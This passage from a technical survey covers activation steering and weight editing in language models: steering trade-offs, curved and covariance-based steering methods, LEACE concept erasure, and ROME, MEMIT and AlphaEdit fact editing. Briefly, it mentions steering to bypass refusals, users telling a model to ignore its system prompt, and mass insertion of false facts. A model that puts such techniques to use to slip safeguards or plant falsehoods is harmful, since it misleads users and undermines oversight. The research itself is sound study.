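Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 12 concepts. As they increased the steering strength, the probabilities of most of the tokens they tracked rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. With a vector for joy, the most likely tokens at very high strength included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The loss rose roughly with the square of the strength near zero and levelled off at high strengths, as expected if the output stops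 depending on the prompt.

The details carried over less well. M correctly identified the winning tokens when the researchers steered at the last layer but generally not at middle layers, where most steering takes place. The S-shaped curve for the concept appeared in most cases, with more exceptions in early layers. Some exceptions came from the measurement. In tests that steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the model judging the output counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil until the researchers gave it stricter instructions. The original instructions also told the judge to accept any related word, even in text that made no sense, so a high concept score did not mean the steering had worked well.

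Taimeskhanov and colleagues also conclude that steering always makes a model worse overall, but this follows only for a perfectly trained model tested on its own training data. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept, and that reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. A model that isn't already at its best on a test could behave this way, because the loss has a nonzero slope at zero steering strength, so a small step in one direction reduces it.

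### The cost in other abilities

On longer text, the useful range of steering strengths can end quickly. *Steerable by Design* (2026) applied a difference in means to a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Doubling the strength raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered a combined score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that strength, the concept score was still rising, but the output was no longer coherent language. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), overall quality in Qwen2.5 7B also peaked at moderate strengths. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) used relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 to move prose between calm and storm. The strongest pushes in the middle layers gave the most control but made the text less coherent. Moving prose from calm to storm was also easier than the reverse,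 so the safe range can differ between the two directions of the same vector.

Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, averaging side effects over eleven measures of language quality, ability and safety. Side effects generally grew with the effect on the target concept. Any activation-steering method that made the model express the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt did also caused more side effects. Methods that learned their intervention through training mostly did better than difference in means, which has no built-in way to avoid changing other behaviour.

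A steering strength that is acceptable on one kind of prompt may not be on another. Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the 2B model, difference in means raised the concept score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance to the user's instruction grew from 0.27 in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency grew from 0.26 to 0.58.

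In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) measured how steering affects reasoning. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a written request into changes to several sparse-autoencoder features. They requested 14 styles, such as humorous or empathetic, while Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. Another model rated how well each answer matched the style and how coherent it was, each out of 5.

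| Model and method | Style | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no style requested | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% |
| 8B, steering | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 70B, no style requested | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| 70B, steering | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |

On average, steering changed the style more than prompting did, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. The results varied widely between styles. In the 8B model, steering towards humour cut accuracy to 32%, whereas steering towards diplomacy, a style the answers already had, left it at 61%. Some of the loss may reflect formatting, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer without the required tag as wrong.

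The larger model lost less accuracy and much less coherence for a similar change in style. It may be more robust, or Auto Steer may only have chosen a weaker push relative to the length of its activations. The researchers tested only one setting per request, so a weaker one might have kept most of the style with less loss of accuracy and coherence.

### Steering within a budget

Raj compared limits of 1, 3 and 5 points on lost accuracy. For each combination of four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour), Raj chose the most effective steering strength within each limit. A strength qualified only if, on each of three multiple-choice tests, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the limit. A chosen strength then passed if, on new questions, it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit.

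| Accuracy budget | Combinations with any permitted steering | Survived on new questions | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

At the 1-point budget, the effect on behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from accuracy. These failures do not prove that steering usually lowers accuracy by more than a point. If steering changed whether the model was right on 6% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses, the true loss would be zero, but the interval would still extend below −1 point and the strength would fail. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect how cautious this test is. The small improvement between the 3-point and 5-point budgets is more informative, because it suggests that loosening the budget soon stops helping.

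Steering that stayed within the budget could still harm abilities the budget didn't cover. At the 3-point setting, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average. Raj used only 64 problems, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average still suggests a risk. Mathematics problems may be more vulnerable than multiple-choice questions because they require a series of correct steps, each of which steering can disturb.

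The effects on behaviour did not always carry over to open-ended replies. On a scale from 0 to 4, steering against sycophancy lowered the average score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. Steering in either direction on hallucination raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering also caused some replies to reach the length limit before finishing.

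The angle between two steering vectors weakly predicts whether steering one behaviour will increase or decrease the other, and gives almost no information about how much. If concepts were simply directions, the angle should indicate the size of the change. Raj took 1,176 measurements, steering each behaviour at a relative strength of 0.2 and recording the change in each of the others. The cosine between the vectors had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the change. When Raj ignored the signs and compared only sizes, the correlation was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

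Depth made more difference to spillover, which averaged about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the models, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths tested. Steering also worked best near the 42% depth in three of the four models, so the layers where steering gives the most control over one behaviour may also be those where it disturbs others most.

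## Whether geometry-aware methods outperform straight-line steering

Geometry-aware steering takes more data and computation than adding a fixed vector, so it has to work better to be worth using. Fair comparisons are hard to set up. A difference-in-means vector will perform worse than almost any other method if the researcher adds it too weakly or at the wrong layer, and a method can change a model's answers to multiple-choice questions without changing what the model writes.

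### Curveball steering, step by step

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, fit a curved surface to a model's activations without deciding beforehand what shape it should have. They use kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). Ordinary PCA finds the straight directions along which data vary most. Kernel PCA first gives each activation extra coordinates, made by multiplying its entries together, and then looks for the directions of greatest variation among all the coordinates. It does this indirectly, through a similarity score for every pair of activations x and y:

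k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)ᵖ

Here γ is a constant and p is 2 or 3. With p = 1, the method reduces to ordinary PCA. A straight line in the new coordinates usually corresponds to a curve in activation space.

To prepare, the researchers run kernel PCA on activations with and without the behaviour, which turns each activation into a short list of coordinates. They average the coordinates for each class, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This is a difference in means in the new coordinates. Then, for each token the model writes, they do the following:

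1. Convert the current activation h into the new coordinates, z.
2. Convert z back into an activation and subtract it from h. The remainder, r, is the part of h that the fitted surface cannot represent.
3. Add α times the steering direction to z.
4. Convert the new coordinates back into an activation, add r, and let the model continue from there.

The conversion back has no exact formula, so they estimate it from the training activations.

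Suppose activations have three entries, and those related to a behaviour lie along the curve (t, t², 0), where t is typically 0 without the behaviour and 2 with it. The current activation is (1, 1.2, 5). If its coordinate on the curve is t = 1, the corresponding point is (1, 1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0.2, 5). Increasing t by 2 gives the point (3, 9, 0), and adding the remainder gives (3, 9.2, 5). Straight-line steering instead adds the difference in means, (2, 4, 0), to the activation. This gives (3, 5.2, 5), whose second entry is far below the curve's value of 9 at t = 3.

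Raval and colleagues first tested straight-line steering and Curveball on artificial data, with two classes placed on patches of a sphere. The methods performed similarly when the sphere was nearly flat. At high curvature, straight-line steering pushed points well off the surface, while Curveball kept them close to it.

They then steered Llama 3.2 1B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. They tested four behaviours with multiple-choice questions. To test four traits, they had the models write open-ended replies, and another model rated each trait from 0 to 100. The table gives the increase over the unsteered model, in percentage points for the multiple-choice questions and in rating points for the traits.

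| Behaviour | Llama, straight | Llama, Curveball | Phi, straight | Phi, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (open-ended) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (open-ended) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
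| Excitement (open-ended) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (open-ended) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball outperformed straight-line steering on self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking in both models, but only when the models chose between lettered answers. Among the traits tested with open-ended answers, only sadness showed an improvement in both models. Curveball did worse on humour in both and no better on excitement in either. For rudeness and corrigibility, the better method depended on the model. The ratings measure only the trait, so they do not show whether either method kept the text coherent.

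The multiple-choice results for Phi probably understate how well straight-line steering works. It moved no choice by more than 3 points, yet it raised the open-ended traits in the same model by 61 to 90 points. When Wu, Zhao and Chen selected the layer and strength on separate concepts, straight-line steering worked far better in Phi-3.5-mini than in a Qwen model of about the same size. Raval and colleagues fixed one layer per model and reported results at the best strength. They scaled both steering directions to length 1, but in different spaces, so the same multiplier can be a much bigger push with one method than with the other.

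They also measured curvature directly. They trained small networks to compress activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them, then divided the length of the shortest path through the data by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. The ratio was often well above 1 and varied between behaviours. However, this definition measures the path in activation space and the straight line in the compressed space, so a network that doubled every length would give a ratio of 2 even without any curvature.

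Curveball's advantage may come partly from varying the length of its steps. For the three behaviours that gained in Llama's multiple-choice test, it took longer steps from activations that were farther from their targets, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, where the straight line did better, and close to zero for most of the open-ended traits. Raval and colleagues propose this correlation as a quick check of whether to use their method. If step length does explain the advantage, a straight vector whose length varied with the input might capture much of the gain.

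### A distance learned from the model's outputs

Spline-based manifold steering requires a researcher to label the activations and know the order of the answers. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with Curveball, removes that requirement. Researchers still supply the possible answers, such as the seven days of the week, but not their order or the right answer to each question. A small network, called an encoder, turns each activation into a short list of numbers. It is trained to make the distance between two lists match the Hellinger distance between the outputs that the two activations produce. An optimiser then looks for the shortest path between two activations, using the encoder to measure length.

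They tested the method on the same four tasks that Wurgaft and colleagues used, in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Lower output energy means the outputs along the path look more natural.

| Task | Output energy, straight | Output energy, learned path | Probability of target at the end, straight | Probability of target at the end, learned path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.101 | 0.009 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
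| Months | 0.112 | 0.046 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Letters | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Ages | 0.188 | 0.531 | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The learned path was more natural than the straight path for weekdays and months, and less natural for letters and ages. It ended with a higher probability on the target in all four tasks, but the path's shape cannot explain this, because the straight path also ends at the target's average activation. The difference is in how much of the activation each method replaced: only 64 dimensions for the straight-line baseline, and all 4,096 for the learned path. When the researchers restricted the encoder to the same 64 dimensions, it did no better than the straight line on the tasks they tried.

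Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven and list testing a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions as a next step. Until someone runs that test, even the weekday result is weak evidence for curvature. On weekdays, they also calculated the exact pullback metric, which the encoder approximates. The paths from the exact metric differed from the learned ones by only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. That could mean the encoder is accurate, or that both paths stay close to the same straight line.

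The spline did not do well in this set-up either. Its energy was within about 11% of the straight line's on every task and higher on two. However, both baselines moved the model so little that the comparison may not be informative.

Neither Curveball nor the learned distance has evidence from a model above 8 billion parameters, and Oozeer and colleagues scored no open-ended text.

### Differences in spread

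Two sets of activations can have the same mean but different spreads. For example, along some direction, activations without a behaviour might take the values −1 and 1, and those with it −3 and 3. The difference in means is zero. Halving every negative value changes the means to 0.25 and 0.75, a difference of 0.5.

Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, build a steering method, HiDRA, on this effect:

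h′ = A⁺ φ⁻¹(φ(Ah) + αd)

The random matrix A expands the activation to 8,192 or more numbers, and φ shrinks the negative ones, typically to 0.7 of their size. The vector d is a difference in means among the expanded numbers. After adding d, the method reverses φ and uses A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, to return to the original space. The method does not fit a curve. The push depends only mildly on the activation, since reversing φ makes it about 1.4 times as large wherever an expanded number is negative.

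HiDRA's gains were small. Compared with another method based on differences in means, it raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 40.6% to 42.2% in Gemma 2 2B and from 37.1% to 39.1% in Llama 3 8B. The test used only about 40 questions, so a single answer changes the truthfulness score by 2.5 points. In multiple-choice tests on Gemma 2 9B, HiDRA beat contrastive activation addition in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the aim was to increase a behaviour, it scored 1 to 5 points higher on five of six behaviours and 15 points lower on short-sightedness. Pham and colleagues tried only two multipliers in each direction, so a different steering strength might have closed some of these gaps. Their only test on a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, was on bypassing refusals and gave mixed results.

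An independent comparison by Yang and colleagues was less favourable. Their cross-language results for Gemma 2 2B include only methods that raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by at least 0.1 on English prompts. Difference in means met this threshold, but HiDRA, a rotation method and ODESteer did not. ODESteer moves activations in several small steps whose direction can change along the way. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 for every single-layer method because the original experiments with three of the trained methods had used it, so the other methods might have done better at a different layer.

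### Better vectors without a curve

The combined score comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark for comparing steering with prompting. A model has to follow an ordinary instruction and include a given concept in its reply, such as terms related to apple trees. Another model gives the reply separate ratings from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency, and the combined score is their harmonic mean. A reply rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the others scores 1.5, and one that ignores the concept scores 0.

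Averaged over four sets of 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, prompting scored 0.894, difference in means 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. The best new steering method, a form of rank-1 representation finetuning called ReFT-r1, scored 0.543. It uses gradient descent to train a single direction both to detect the concept and to make the steered model write about it. ReFT-r1 still steers in a straight line, so a better choice of direction was enough to more than double the score of difference in means.

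Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, improved the direction without gradient descent. Their vector starts as the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all concepts. It may still contain irrelevant properties, such as the topic of the examples, so they calculate

M = Sₜ − r S̄

The matrix Sₜ describes how the target's activations spread around the overall average, S̄ is the average of the same matrix over the other concepts, and r sets how heavily to penalise directions that the other concepts share. The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions in which the target spreads most compared with the other concepts. The method keeps only the part of the vector that lies along these directions, then adds it in the usual way.

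To test whether the correction removes irrelevant properties, the researchers drew about 90% of the training examples from a single topic. The uncorrected vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the corrected vector still scored 0.543. The uncorrected vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, compared with 0.07 after the correction.

The main comparison covered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where every test except AxBench uses a scale from 0 to 100:

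| Test | Unsteered | Short prompt | Difference in means | Contrastive covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

This comparison is fairer than the tests of the curved methods because the researchers added the difference in means and the contrastive covariance vector at the same layer, tried the same range of relative strengths, and tuned each one separately for each concept. All the tests scored written text. Contrastive covariance had two extra settings to tune, but it still scored 0.70 on AxBench with both fixed. In a separate study, 23 people rated 296 replies and ranked five methods in the same order as the judging model. Across the three models, contrastive covariance scored 75% to 151% higher than difference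 in means on AxBench.

Tuning may account for some of the differences between papers. Difference in means scored 0.48 here but 0.32 in the original AxBench results for the same model at a nearby layer, though the concepts and the judging model also differed. Prompting scores varied less between papers. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports 1.079 for prompting in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 1.075 in the original results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but it chose the best of 20 strengths for each feature, while prompting had nothing to tune.

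### Learning from preferences and from requests

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained vectors on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept (y_c) and one without (y). Their method, RePS, increases

Δ = (β/|y_c|) log p(y_c) − (1/|y|) log p(y)

while the vector is active. The model computes both probabilities with steering switched on, |y| is the number of tokens in a reply, and β gives extra weight to a concept reply that the unsteered model finds unlikely. A second term does the reverse, training the model to prefer the ordinary reply when the direction is projected out. An earlier preference method also penalised the steered model for departing from the original. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped this penalty because a good steered reply, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, is supposed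 to be improbable.

They tested several interventions, including a single added vector and LoReFT, which changes activations along four learned directions by amounts that depend on the activation. The scores below are for AxBench concepts.

| Model | Prompting | RePS, single vector | RePS, LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.606 | 0.805 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.757 |
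| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 0.651 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 0.436 |

The single vector reached 82% to 83% of prompting's score in every row, so there is no sign that it stops working in larger models. The layer made more difference than model size. With concepts from layer 10 of the 2B model, the vector scored 0.756 against prompting's 0.698, while at layer 31 of the 9B model it reached only 58% of prompting's score. The more flexible LoReFT did best in the smallest model and worst in the largest. Poor tuning may explain this, since Wu, Yu and colleagues say a longer search could help, although each combination of method and training objective received the same number of trial runs, 72 on the smaller models and 168 on the larger ones. The difference-in-means scores came from the original benchmark, without such a search.

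RePS needs a new round of training for every concept. *HyperSteer* (2025) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce a vector from a written request. In the best version, the hypernetwork also takes as input the main model's activations for the user's prompt, so the same request can give different vectors for different prompts. This addresses the problem that one vector may not suit every input, without estimating the shape of the activations. The training compute per concept falls as the number of concepts grows.

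### Where prompting stands in 2026

By October 2026, prompting no longer had the highest AxBench score. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced a method that imitates the effect of a prompt by learning a direction and a gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token. Its strongest version acts at every layer and, in the tests by Yang and colleagues, beat a well-written prompt on the combined score. The table shows changes in score, on scales from 0 to 2, for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights, and FLAS learns which direction to move from each point in activation space.

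| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt imitation, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

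Every method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, including fine-tuning, also lost more relevance. The activation methods showed the same trade-off in Yang and colleagues' wider average of side effects. FLAS, the closest of these to steering along a curved path, had a larger effect than any trained single vector, but it lost the most relevance, and its gain in other languages was only 0.47.

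Difference in means looks much better when the target is broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* tested three levels of detail for personality, sentiment and language style, choosing the steering strength on separate validation questions. These are average combined scores out of 4 for Gemma 2 9B:

| Level of detail | Example | Prompting | Difference in means | RePS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
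| What to express | High enthusiasm | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| How to express it | Celebratory emphasis | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Exact wording | Include "hooray" | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |

For a broad intention, steering with a difference-in-means vector worked as well as a prompt without examples. It failed almost completely when the reply had to contain a particular expression, perhaps because adding the same vector at every token cannot make a word appear once in a suitable place. But RePS also adds a constant vector and often succeeded, so steering in a straight line was not the only obstacle. AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, and many of them are narrow, which may be one reason difference in means scores so badly there.

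Steering has clearer advantages when a prompt loses its influence. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3 8B towards five concepts over 20-turn conversations. With a system prompt, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 91% at the start to 71% by the end. With contrastive covariance it fell from 93% to 80%, and with difference in means from 36% to 10%.

Wu, Yu and colleagues tested the opposite task, keeping a concept out of the replies while users told the model to ignore its system prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the RePS vector scored 0.73 out of 2, compared with 0.28 for a system prompt placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. Prompting did worse in the 27B model than in smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, including the user's instruction to ignore the system prompt.

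## Editing: erasing concepts and rewriting facts

Subtracting a steering vector can keep a concept out of a model's replies, but it shifts every activation equally, so a linear probe can still find the concept. Some editing methods erase a concept so that linear probes can no longer find it, and others change the weights so that the model answers a factual question differently. The main methods of both kinds rely on a covariance matrix, which records how activations vary together, and do not fit curves.

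### Erasing a concept

The simplest way to erase a concept is to project out the difference in means. For example, suppose the concept is grammatical number and activations have two entries. The first is tense (1 for past, −1 for present), and the second is the sum of tense and number (1 for plural, −1 for singular). If all four combinations are equally common, the average activation is (0, 1) for plural and (0, −1) for singular, so the difference in means is (0, 2). Projecting it out sets the second entry to zero.

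| Tense and number | Original | Plain projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, plural | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Past, singular | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Present, plural | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Present, singular | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Plain projection makes singular and plural activations identical, but it also deletes the second entry's information about tense. Its mean squared change is 2. *LEACE* (2023), by researchers at EleutherAI and other institutions, introduced least-squares concept erasure, which removes grammatical number just as completely with a mean squared change of 1.

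The method relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer if and only if all classes have the same average activation. The "if" part has a short proof. For any convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that most probes minimise in training, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss at that class's average activation. So when all classes have the same average, no choice of weights can beat a constant answer.

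Many edits would make the averages equal. LEACE finds the one with the smallest mean squared change, among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant:

h′ = h − W⁻¹PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall average activation and W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by W whitens the activations: they then vary equally in every direction, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁻¹ converts that part back to the original coordinates. If the concept has two classes whose averages differ by δ, the formula becomes

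h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

Plain projection also subtracts a multiple of δ, but calculates it with an ordinary dot product, which ignores that perpendicular directions can be correlated. In the example, the second entry tends to rise and fall with the first, so some of its content has nothing to do with number. The second entry minus the first is exactly the number, and LEACE subtracts only that. The same formula gives the smallest change under every inner product, so researchers do not have to choose one. The causal inner product also uses an inverse covariance, but it does require that choice.

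### Testing what a model relies on

Erasure can test whether a model uses a concept. The LEACE experiments erased part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. They edited the layers in order, because each edit changes the activations that the next layer receives. For comparison, other runs erased random directions or used a version of plain projection. The table shows the models' loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

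| Model | No erasure | Random directions | LEACE | Plain projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |

Random erasure made no measurable difference, so these models seem to rely on part of speech. Plain projection alone would have exaggerated this reliance. It left the models performing worse than a predictor based only on token frequency, which scores 2.90. Erasure reduced performance slightly more in the larger LLaMA models, but across four Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the reduction rose and fell as size increased.

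In BERT, an older language model, erasing part-of-speech information from a single layer did the most damage at layer 11, although linear probes detected that information most accurately in earlier layers.

LEACE unexpectedly made activations grow without limit at certain layers of some models, because its projection can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection cannot do. Mixing in some orthogonal projection where necessary solved the problem.

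### What erasure leaves behind

A nonlinear classifier may still detect a concept after erasure has made the class averages equal. Suppose that, after erasure, singular activations always have the value 0 in some direction, while plural ones have the value −1 or 1 equally often. A linear probe learns nothing from this value, but squaring it separates singular from plural perfectly. A small neural network could learn to do this, and the model's later layers might too.

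Even a simple cut-off can sometimes recover the concept. If three-quarters of the plural values were 1 and the rest were −3, their average would still be 0. With equal numbers of singular and plural examples, a cut-off at 0.5 would classify 87.5% of them correctly. The theorem allows this because it covers convex losses but not accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which measures how often a score ranks a positive example above a negative one. The AUROC in this example would be 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

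Other methods try to make the whole distribution of activations independent of the concept. The LEACE researchers doubt that this can work in general. Earlier nonlinear methods that hid a concept from one type of classifier often failed against others, and in the worst case a network could store the information in something like a code. They conjecture that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier while preserving everything else.

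### A weight matrix as a store of facts

To rewrite a fact, researchers first need to know where the model retrieves it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. They then restored the original activations one at a time, and restoring the one for the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, mostly through the feed-forward part of the layers, which works on each token separately.

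The feed-forward part of a layer ends by multiplying a vector k by a weight matrix W and adding the result to the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues treat k as a key that identifies the subject and Wk as a value that contains the facts the model has stored about it. If the keys were perpendicular and had length 1, W could be the sum of every value times its transposed key. Multiplying W by a key would then return only that key's value. Real keys overlap, so changing the value for one key also changes what W returns for others.

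Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) inserts a new key-value pair. The key k* is the key for the subject's name, averaged over 50 random openings placed before the name. An optimiser then searches for a value y* that makes the model give the new answer without changing much else about the subject. These steps resemble steering at a single token, but the last step changes W so that the model produces y* without further intervention.

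Let e = y* − Wk* be the gap between the new value and the current one. The change Δ must satisfy Δk* = e, and many matrices do. ROME chooses the one that disturbs the stored values least, by minimising the sum of ‖Δk‖² over all stored keys. If C is the sum of kkᵀ over those keys, this total is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ. At the minimum, ΔC must equal some vector a times k*ᵀ, so Δ = a k*ᵀC⁻¹. The condition Δk* = e then fixes a:

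Δ = e k*ᵀC⁻¹ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The edit therefore changes the output for any other key k by

Δk = [k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)] e

This ratio has the same form as the one in LEACE, with δ and Σ replaced by k* and C. C is a covariance matrix computed without subtracting the mean.

Suppose the stored keys are (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the new key is (1, 1). C is then diagonal, with entries 9 and 1. Without C in the formula, the edit would change the two stored values by 1.5e and 0.5e. Including C makes these changes 0.3e and 0.9e, which reduces the total squared change from 2.5‖e‖² to 0.9‖e‖². The covariance protects values stored along the direction where the keys are largest, but allows a larger change along the other direction. In practice, researchers estimate C from Wikipedia text, so the protection is weaker for keys that rarely occur when the model processes such text.

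### Thousands of facts at once

ROME stores each new fact exactly, one at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together by allowing small errors. It minimises the squared errors on the new and stored facts combined. If K₁ contains the new keys and E the gaps, the solution is

Δ = E K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ multiplied by a constant, usually about 15,000, that sets the weight given to the old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the switch from an exact requirement to least squares as the main difference between the two methods. For a single fact, the formula gives ROME's update multiplied by s/(1 + s), where s = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. With the numbers above, s is 10/9, so the edit closes only 53% of the gap. MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers, such as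 layers 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. It recalculates the gap after each layer, so later layers can close some of what remains.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 false facts from the CounterFact dataset in one batch. The new answer then had a higher probability than the true one for 98.9% of the facts in GPT-J and 97.2% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. ROME, applied one fact at a time, reached 50.2% in GPT-J, no better than chance. MEMIT's edits also affected similar subjects that should not have changed. The share of these subjects for which the true answer had the higher probability fell from 83.5% to 73.7% in GPT-J and from 81.6% to 70.8% in GPT-NeoX.

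Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off by editing only in directions that stored keys do not use. If the only stored key were (3, 0), a change that acts on the second entry could never affect it. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a matrix P that sends every stored key to zero, so that

(W + ΔP)k = Wk

for each of them. The columns of P come from the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero. But if the stored keys were (3, 0) and (0, 1), there would be no such direction and the method could not edit anything. Real eigenvalues are seldom exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything below 0.01 as zero. They estimate C from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only keys similar to those in the sample.

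After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of edited facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. In GPT-J, both methods scored above 98%. AlphaEdit also disturbed neighbouring facts less than MEMIT did, but it still lowered their score in Llama from 89.5% to 67.9%.

### How damage accumulates

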